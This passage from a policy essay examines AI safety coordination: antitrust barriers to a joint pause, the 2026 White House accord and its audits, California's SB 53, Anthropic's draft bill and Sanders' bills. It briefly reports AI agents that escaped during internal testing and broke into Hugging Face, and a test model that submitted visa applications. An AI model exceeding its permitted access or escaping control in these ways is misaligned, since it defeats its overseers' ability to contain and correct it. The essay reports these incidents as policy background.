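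Trump asked why AI executives would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". His explanation does not fit well with the moat theory, because rules that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect them from competitors. The Republican senator Josh Hawley was closer to the antimonopoly left, telling a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption.

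### The case for a narrow exemption

The best argument for an exemption is that a verified pause may be badly needed and current law could punish companies for agreeing to one. Felstead, who works on AI policy at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure the industry has, and that a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against it. He does not want to free the companies from antitrust law in general. He thinks the industry is worryingly concentrated and that suspicion of agreements among rivals is well founded.

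The prospect of a lawsuit can deter a company even if it expects to win. Felstead warned in June of years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general that federal officials cannot stop. *Buist* was filed less than three months later, in response to little more than an essay and some approving replies. A signed agreement with inspections would give plaintiffs much more evidence.

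Most antitrust specialists apparently prefer official guidance to a special exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected experts' views in November, and virtually none wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common answer was that guidance or business review letters would be enough. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that Congress would pass rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas an agency can easily withdraw its guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts, so its survey is only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

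Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing, but it is a poor solution for a joint pause, because a letter from the Justice Department does not prevent subscribers or a state from suing. An expert who preferred guidance also cited the engineers' case as a reason agencies arguably cannot allow less competition for the sake of safety at all. If so, the agencies cannot approve a pause on safety grounds, and the companies have to go to Congress, as the Supreme Court suggested in 1978. On this point, the companies' request is more defensible than the word "ruse" implies.

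Felstead had earlier proposed in Lawfare using the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information as a model, and the Schiff-Banks bill follows that exemption closely. But telling a rival about a software flaw does customers almost no harm, while a joint pause could do them a great deal. An exemption for pauses should therefore have stricter conditions than the bill provides. The law could require a public official to approve each pause, and approval could expire after a few months unless the companies showed that the danger remained. The government could publish the terms with the sensitive details removed. The law could also require companies to put the money they saved into safety research or hand it over, so they would have much less reason to use the exemption for profit.

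An antitrust exemption would allow labs to pause together but wouldn't require any of them to join, and in the two-lab example a lab that joined could still gain 1 by cheating. The exemption could help deter cheating, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. If the pact were lawful, the labs could include a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating and expect a court to enforce it, though only against labs that had signed.

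Felstead thought the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term, was for Congress to require developers to stop when their models crossed specified thresholds. Companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring, so they would need no antitrust exemption, and companies that preferred to race would also have to stop.

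## The White House accord of September 2026

Amodei had asked for the government's help with a joint slowdown. On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after his essay appeared, he and the leaders of five other companies signed a two-page safety agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It contained voluntary commitments to internal controls, outside audits and supervision by the companies' own boards, but no limit on the speed of AI development.

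### What the companies promised

Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

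The accord applies to today's frontier models, although its title suggests that it concerns only AI far more capable than people. Trump had decided that the government should call all AI "super intelligence" and signed an order to that effect the same day, as The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explained.

Mascellino (2026) described four layers of checks in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It looks for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure its models do not get into other people's systems. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems found. Next, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent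 committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company carries out the repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They left open the possibility of regulation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

The accord had no deadlines, penalties or enforcer. It also set no level of danger at which a company should stop, as the companies' own policies do. When to stop was already a practical question, because OpenAI had halted training of its most capable models nine days before Brockman signed and had not yet resumed. Under the accord, if an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the company could continue training while it repaired them.

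That made the accord easy to sign. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a company that goes fast while its rival goes slow still gets a payoff of 4, minus the price of an audit. Nvidia would have had a particular reason to refuse a speed limit, because it sells chips to the other signatories and would lose business if they slowed down.

### Why the cartel charge mostly misses

All four defendants in *Buist* signed the accord, eleven days after the subscribers sued them for allegedly agreeing to slow down. But an agreement to hire auditors is much safer under antitrust law than an agreement on speed. It is close to the narrow safety agreement that Askell and her colleagues recommended. Customers lose little from it, and a company can still release a better model sooner if it wants to.

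The regular meetings carry more risk, because executives who meet to discuss standards can also discuss release dates. Trump's signature would not protect them if they did. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved it.

The entrenchment charge is also fairly weak for now, since the accord imposes no costs on small developers. It would become stronger if Congress acted on the suggestion to codify the steps, because the first draft of the law would be standards that six very large companies had written in their own meetings.

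### An audit without an audit law

The scheme closely resembles the American rules for company accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It made the managers of public companies assess their own financial controls, made the larger companies pay an outside auditor to check that assessment, and put an independent board committee in charge of the auditor. The accord has rough counterparts to all three requirements.

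But an outside audit had just failed, so Congress went further. The Act set up a public board to inspect the auditors, stopped them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, and made it a crime for a chief executive to knowingly certify false accounts. The six AI companies can choose their own auditors, and no public body inspects the auditors' work or punishes a false report.

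Financial auditors can also check a company against detailed accounting rules, while AI evaluators have much less guidance. Anthropic found its own tests for biological danger too ambiguous to settle whether a model was safe, and an outside auditor using the same tests would probably have the same problem. Regular meetings on standards could help, and are perhaps the most useful part of the accord if the companies take them seriously.

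### "Self-policing"

Trump used the critics' favourite word himself when he told reporters outside the West Wing, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." He also called the accord "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes him calling it "almost like a constitution".

*'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, reported the backlash against a "self-policing" accord and continuing calls for stronger action. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, had similarly attacked an earlier executive order on AI for being completely voluntary. "That means any AI company can totally ignore it," he said in Common Dreams.

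Lieu's objection applies to the accord too, although a company that openly broke a promise to the president would probably face some political consequences, depending on the president. Common Dreams noted that AI companies had donated to Trump's 2024 campaign and to the $600 million ballroom he wanted to build. On this view, the companies are policing themselves, overseen by a politician they help to fund, and a law would not solve the problem if it left enforcement to the same administration. Teachout's demand that state attorneys general and private citizens be able to sue would address this problem better than a federal audit requirement alone.

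Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This is a different idea, and more promising in theory, because rivals have a commercial motive to expose one another's lapses. But each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, so rivals would have little information to act on. If the companies did catch a lapse and jointly punished the competitor responsible, for example by refusing to do business with it, that competitor could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

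### What safety advocates wanted instead

In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* (2023), the Center for AI Safety strongly supported the commitments that companies made to President Biden and hoped they would "set the stage" for binding ones. Three years later, those pledges had evidently not led to binding federal law, and the federal government was collecting voluntary commitments again. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the new accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

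The center's newsletter also described the new commitments as voluntary. In the same issue, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduced Team Human, a new campaign that wants countries to agree on a slowdown.

Team Human's demand shows that the two complaints about the accord can have different remedies. Congress could largely end self-policing by making the four layers compulsory and giving a regulator power to fine companies, but companies that passed their audits could still race as fast as before. An international speed limit would deal with the race but could leave the same companies in control of the technology and its profits. A progressive who cares mainly about corporate power might reasonably prefer the audit law, and someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years might prefer the speed limit.

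Secrecy was another concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, had organised a letter to Trump on 9 September about a separate voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the signatories objected to a confidential process and insisted that the framework "must be public". Trump did publish the accord on Truth Social, so the public can read the companies' promises, but it will need the auditors' findings to know whether the companies kept them.

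### The case for an accord now

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Zuckerberg defended the accord as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, and said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls. Amodei was more guarded at the same meeting, saying that "the technology has very real risks" and that the mechanism for dealing with them was "still under discussion".

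A stronger argument is that the accord could begin at once, whereas a treaty might take years or never arrive. Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). While he held that position, no treaty was available, and audits at six companies were better than none. Inspection also has to come first in Amodei's plan. If outside evaluators learn how to check a company's controls now, governments that later want a verified slowdown will have people who know how to do the checks.

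But this is only an argument for preferring the accord to waiting for a treaty. Congress could require the same audits of American companies without China's agreement, and a company that believed in the audits would lose little by supporting such a law. The accord also differs from a treaty in purpose, since all six signatories could keep every promise and still go as fast as they liked. Trump made his own preference fairly clear that day by backing a rapid expansion of data centres, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported.

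### A task force and some deadlines

In October the accord gained something like a supervisor. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would head a new Super Intelligence Force. Ferguson had already voiced suspicion of the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, so he is unlikely to support a cartel. Critics worried about regulatory capture will be less reassured by another of the force's vice chairs, Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

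The task force's first action was a response to an incident at Anthropic. A model in testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told AI companies to report such incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Reporting to the government goes further than the accord, which sends reports to a company's own board.

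On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed deadlines with them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) set out the schedule. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

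The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against, which is an odd order. Those standards are also internal, so a company with low standards could pass easily. It would make more sense for the six to agree on minimum standards in the meetings they have already promised to hold, and to let the auditors comment on them first.

The schedule also suggests that the promised audits had barely begun. More than two months after signing, the companies were giving themselves until the end of the year to hire the auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI were further along because both had already brought in outside evaluators. But METR's November report on Anthropic was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not whether its safety controls work.

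The deadlines may give the accord slightly more legal force than "morally binding" implies. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has used that power against firms that broke their published privacy promises. A company's failure to hire an auditor by 31 December would be easier to prove than a breach of a vague promise of "robust" controls. The commission would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and Ferguson would have to be willing to bring the case.

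A company could also meet the deadline without learning much about its safety. Stan pointed out that auditors have no set date to finish, so a company that hires an auditor in December and receives no report until the following winter will still have met the deadline.

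## Limits set by law: the safety advocates' answer

A company that ignores the White House accord faces no set penalty, and companies that sign a stricter pact may face an antitrust suit. Many safety advocates therefore want the limits set by law. If a public body sets a limit, applies it to every frontier company and punishes breaches, the companies have not made a private pact, so the cartel charge no longer applies. Even the subscribers who sued over the alleged slowdown pact did not object to companies lobbying for regulation.

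The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thought it "extremely natural" to use domestic regulation for this purpose, because one of the state's basic jobs is to solve coordination problems that private actors won't. He wanted companies whose products might kill everyone to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also wanted it to be illegal for them to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that they met clear standards.

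Some reasons for suspicion remain when the limit is set by law. In the example of the two labs, each lab saves 4 when both slow down, whether they agree to it themselves or a regulator orders it. An industry that can shape the law may therefore earn what a cartel would have earned. But voters can read a law and replace the people who passed it, and a regulator can end the limit when the labs want it to continue. How much these checks protect the public depends on who writes the rules.

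### Licences, tests, thresholds and speed limits

A licensing law makes it illegal to train or release a powerful model without the government's permission. Licences differ in how much they restrict competition. Anyone who passes the test can get a driving licence, but New York kept the number of its taxi licences nearly fixed for decades, and by 2014 one cost around a million dollars. If AI licences were limited in number like taxi licences, they would protect the leading companies even if those companies had no part in writing the law.

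Under mandatory testing, a company can build what it likes but must let an evaluator examine the model, and the government can block its release. A check at release comes too late for some dangers. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during OpenAI's internal testing.

Either kind of law has to say which developers it covers, usually with a compute threshold, a set amount of calculation used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) FLOPs. A company knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, whereas it can measure a model's abilities only afterwards. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so more powerful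 models gradually fall below a fixed threshold.

A speed limit on automated AI research would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Suppose a company needs 60 days to build each generation with the previous one's help. Without a wait, it could build about six generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about five, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to trigger it. A regulator would probably need inspectors inside the company to enforce the rule.

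### What California already requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. They cannot punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger.

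But each company writes its own framework, and SB 53 does not let the state block a model that fails a test. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals for federal law, names two duties for developers that go beyond the laws in California and New York: to publish regular reports on their overall level of risk and to regularly engage independent evaluators.

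### Sam Altman asks for licensing

Altman made the best-known request for AI licensing at a Senate hearing in May 2023, two months after the pause letter. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and could withdraw the licence from a company that broke the safety standards. The standards would include testing whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping, and independent experts would audit the companies. He said the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers.

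OpenAI's later conduct weakens the suspicion that Altman wanted to make it harder for other companies to catch up. That suspicion came easily because OpenAI had the most capable model on the market at the time of the hearing. A month later, Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful models would be "disastrous".

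If OpenAI had wanted licensing to protect it from challengers, it should have wanted it more in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how cheaply a challenger could catch up. Instead, Altman turned against it. OpenAI's behavior looks more like supporting strict rules only while they were unlikely than like trying to entrench itself. The change of president may also have mattered, since Trump's administration was hostile to regulation and wanted American companies to beat China.

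### Anthropic's essays and Anthropic's bill

In June 2026 Amodei argued, in an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency laws were no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, third parties would test the most powerful models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

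He also explained that he had not asked for this sooner because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 which tests would matter. Anthropic had learned from its own safety policy that requirements of little value could easily take up 95 percent of the compliance work, and a bad law is much harder to fix than a company policy. In January, Transformer had called Amodei's proposals timid and accused Anthropic of having watered down bills in the past.

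Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed ways to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. The government could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It could also pay them from a common fund and make them wait before taking a job with a developer. These rules would address much of Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen. Under the framework, fines would rise with a company's global revenue. Anthropic also said that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and that obeying federal rules should not protect a company from being sued.

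The bill Anthropic showed members of Congress was much weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The labs could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

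Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, raised further objections to the draft bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. The draft would also override SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the bill would probably make a frontier model harder to stop than it already was.

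Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill translated the company's framework into legislative language but left out some of what Anthropic ultimately wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for. Cimino's description is hard to accept, because the framework suggested that the government might license evaluators, while the draft let evaluators approve themselves. Cimino promised to revise the clause that overrode state laws.

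The draft is good evidence that incumbents write rules to suit themselves, but it fits poorly with the charge that they use rules to keep out challengers. A company trying to burden its challengers would ask for expensive tests, and these audits would have been cheap. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quoted, expected auditors to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

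Anthropic may also have been afraid of the government. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, sent it a letter telling it to keep two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). So the government could already stop a deployment by letter. Anthropic then had good reason to want a law with published tests and a right of appeal, which would restrain officials as well as companies, but this does not explain why the evaluators should certify themselves.

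On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a much stronger law. As Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described them, companies would have to:

1. assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
2. submit models to tests by government agencies or by organisations that those agencies license;
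3. admit embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access;
4. obey a speed limit that prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement;
5. keep to a moderate rate of progress across the industry.

The government could block training and internal use as well as release, which goes further than the June proposals. Licensed testers would also correct one of the worst faults in the October draft. But the five principles are still only an outline, and Anthropic's last attempt to turn an outline into a bill lost much of the content. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

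Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the speed limit by itself. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the company now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research aimed at improving later ones, while Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law. The difference is roughly what the prisoner's dilemma predicts. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is short, but it is a real sacrifice, and Anthropic made it before any rival had agreed to do the same.

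Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought such a law unlikely to pass. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A separate House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

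### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Left critics make two complaints about industry influence, and the two require opposite corrections. The first is that companies will write rules too weak to restrain them. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other groups, including antimonopoly organisations such as the Open Markets Institute, launched a People's AI Action Plan, arguing that lobbyists for the technology and oil industries should not write the rules for AI. The groups had recently helped defeat an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

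Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) that unions and consumer advocates had a similar objection to a bipartisan bill in June 2026. The bill would have required audits of the leading labs twice a year but frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Anthropic's October draft proposed much the same exchange, with weaker enforcement.

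The other complaint, the entrenchment charge, is that the rules will burden challengers too much. How serious this is depends partly on how competitive the industry would be without safety rules. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Training a frontier model is very expensive while answering a question costs almost nothing, and companies with more users can collect more data to improve their models. If they are right, a few companies will dominate with or without safety rules, and the government should consider regulating their prices or funding a public competitor.

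Goldstein and Salib (2026), who both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They argue that followers can match the best model about six months later at a fraction of the cost, as DeepSeek's V3 did with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also think user data has become less important, because models now learn mainly by practising on problems that engineers design. Their hopeful view of competition makes the entrenchment charge more serious, because if cheap followers keep the leaders from overcharging, a law that held the followers back would do a lot of damage.

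Safety advocates reply that the rules can exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would set duties that vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

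This reply is good for start-ups, and fairly good on direct costs for a challenger that has just crossed the threshold. If testing and reporting cost $20 million a year, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.02 percent for one earning $100 billion. The smaller company is at a disadvantage, but probably not a fatal one if it is also raising billions to train its models.

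Delay could hurt a challenger more than a leader. If a leader's new model fails a test, the leader can keep selling its previous one. A challenger's first frontier model may be its only competitive product, and the company may have borrowed heavily to train it. If rivals can match any model within six months, a three-month wait for approval would use up half the time in which the challenger could charge extra for having the best one. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting deadlines for its decisions and testing small developers' models first.

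The effect of a speed limit depends on its design. If every company may improve its models by the same amount each year, the leader keeps its lead and no challenger can legally catch up. If the law instead sets a ceiling on capability that rises over time, challengers can climb to it as fast as they like while the leaders wait for it to rise. The second design would shrink the leaders' advantage rather than entrench it. Amodei's fifth principle, on the rate of progress "across the industry", could describe either design. His fourth is easier on challengers, because a waiting period that applies only to the most capable models would delay the leader first.

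The exemption also weakens safety. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained V3 with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than a third of Anthropic's threshold. A follower like this could match a model that the government had tested and restricted, without having to be tested itself. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggested that the law might eventually need a threshold based on what models can do. Such a threshold would also cover small companies with dangerous models, so legislators will at some point have to choose between exempting challengers and testing every dangerous model.

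None of these thresholds prevents capture of the regulator. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academics and civil society, and the industry can afford to send the most experts. One of the framework's optional safeguards would limit the agency to acting on listed violations rather than its own assessment of the risk. That protects companies from arbitrary officials, but if the evaluators were too lenient, the agency would have to accept their verdict. Teachout's proposal to let states and private citizens enforce the law would help here.

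### Whether a publicly owned developer would need limits too

Some on the left would rather change who owns the companies than regulate them. But a worker-owned or public developer would still have rivals. Carlsmith gave an example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if your rival does, and only 10 percent if neither rushes. To complete the example, suppose that surviving in a world you lead is worth 100 to you, a world your rival leads is worth 40, and a shared one is worth 70. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning. Your payoffs are then:

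| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 63 | 16 |
| **You rush** | 50 | 33 |

A developer does better by holding back if its rival does too, but by rushing if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because neither side wants to cheat once it trusts the other. A limit that both sides can verify could be enough, even without heavy penalties. Carlsmith warned, however, that a developer who doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever anyone else does.

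Nothing in this table depends on shareholders. The Soviet Union had none and still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons, and crew-owned fishing boats can overfish. Carlsmith discussed restraint in general, not ownership, but his reasoning applies to any two developers that fear each other's success.

One careless developer can also undo everyone else's caution. Amodei wrote in November that "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public, even if the others operated safely. If six developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 0.6 percent. If one cuts corners and its risk rises to 10 percent, the total rises to more than 10 percent, even if the other five stay as careful as before. Turning those five into cooperatives would therefore do little to reduce the risk unless a rule also bound the careless one.

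The left answers that ownership decides how hard companies will fight the rule, and the table supports this too. If a company's investors want the profits of being first, a shared outcome is worth less to them. If that value falls from 70 to 50, holding back together is worth only 45, so the company does better by rushing even if it trusts its rival completely. The profit motive then turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A company in that position also has reason to spend money on weakening the law, as OpenAI did when it opposed outside audits in several states. Hashim thought Anthropic's October draft read like business interests winning out over safety.

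Public ownership would weaken that motive but could create another problem, because a government that owned a leading developer would be regulating itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs after years of complaints that the commission was too lenient. Carlsmith's main worry about international limits was that they would concentrate power over AI in too few hands, and a single public developer would raise the same concern.

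Ownership matters most for the size of the penalty needed to deter a violation. Suppose that a company expects to gain $10 billion by secretly breaking a limit and has a 50 percent chance of being caught. Only a fine of more than $20 billion would deter it, which is over 20,000 times the most that California can seek for a violation of SB 53. If the company's owners could keep only a tenth of the gain, a fine of just over $2 billion would be enough. A regulator would still have to enforce the limit, but its job would be much easier.

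## Left campaigns for a compulsory halt

Amodei's proposed law would slow AI development under a regulator's supervision, but Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wanted to stop that development. In 2026 he proposed one bill to halt construction of AI data centres and another to ban superintelligence. In November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to freeze the leading companies' models at their current level. A law or a court order would impose these halts, so the companies would not need an antitrust exemption.

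### A ban on new data centres

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) on 25 March and announced it with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, the warehouses of chips used to train and run AI models. The ban would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", as well as any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts of electricity and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Builders would have to stop work already under way, but existing data centres could keep running.

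The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews AI products before release, to check that they are safe and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and spread the companies' wealth among the public;
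- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities approve.

The bill would also immediately ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres or large-scale training in any country without comparable laws. The United States lacks laws that meet the whole list, and few if any other countries have them, so the ban would at first apply almost everywhere.

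Sanders relied heavily on statements by people who make AI in the bill's findings, which give the reasons for the law. He quoted Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. He also cited Demis Hassabis, who said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Elon Musk, who said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. All three remarks were recent, made between December and February, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Sanders also quoted the 2023 pause letter, including its fallback request for a government moratorium.

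Sanders accepted the safety advocates' account of the race, in which each company would slow down if it could count on the others to do the same. He disagreed with the companies about who should make them slow down.

The findings also include the kind of claim that Doctorow calls criti-hype. Sanders quoted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicting that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. He printed the fortunes of several of the billionaires beside their predictions (Musk's was $826.6 billion), which draws attention to who would profit if they were right. But the case for a national halt still depends partly on the predictions being true. If AI turned out to be much weaker than predicted, the bill's concerns about electricity costs and pollution would remain, but Congress could address those through ordinary rules for data centres.

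### From a letter to a ban on superintelligence

On 10 August Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to honour their earlier promises to pause. He argued that AI "capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold", citing the break-in at Hugging Face and the first use of AI to create new viruses. He wrote that if the companies did not act, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will."

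The Anthropic promise he quoted dated from 2023, and the company had given up its unconditional form in February. That weakened the letter as an appeal to Anthropic to keep its word but strengthened the argument for a law. The letter also left out Google and Musk's company, which could have continued development if the other three had stopped. OpenAI did slow down that month, but it had already delayed its new model, Astra, the week before the letter, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause*.

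Sanders announced his second bill on 3 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The agency could also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from a model, or the destruction of a superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, listed penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means dissolving them.

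After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This closely resembles the licensing Altman requested in 2023 and later rejected.

The penalties are much harsher than the fines under California's SB 53. But a government might hesitate to dissolve a company worth more than a trillion dollars, especially if hospitals and pension funds depended on it. Executives who expected that hesitation would probably fear prison more than dissolution.

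The definition of superintelligence needs more work. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that Sanders described it on social media as "an artificial mind smarter than any human". But Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A separate clause covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

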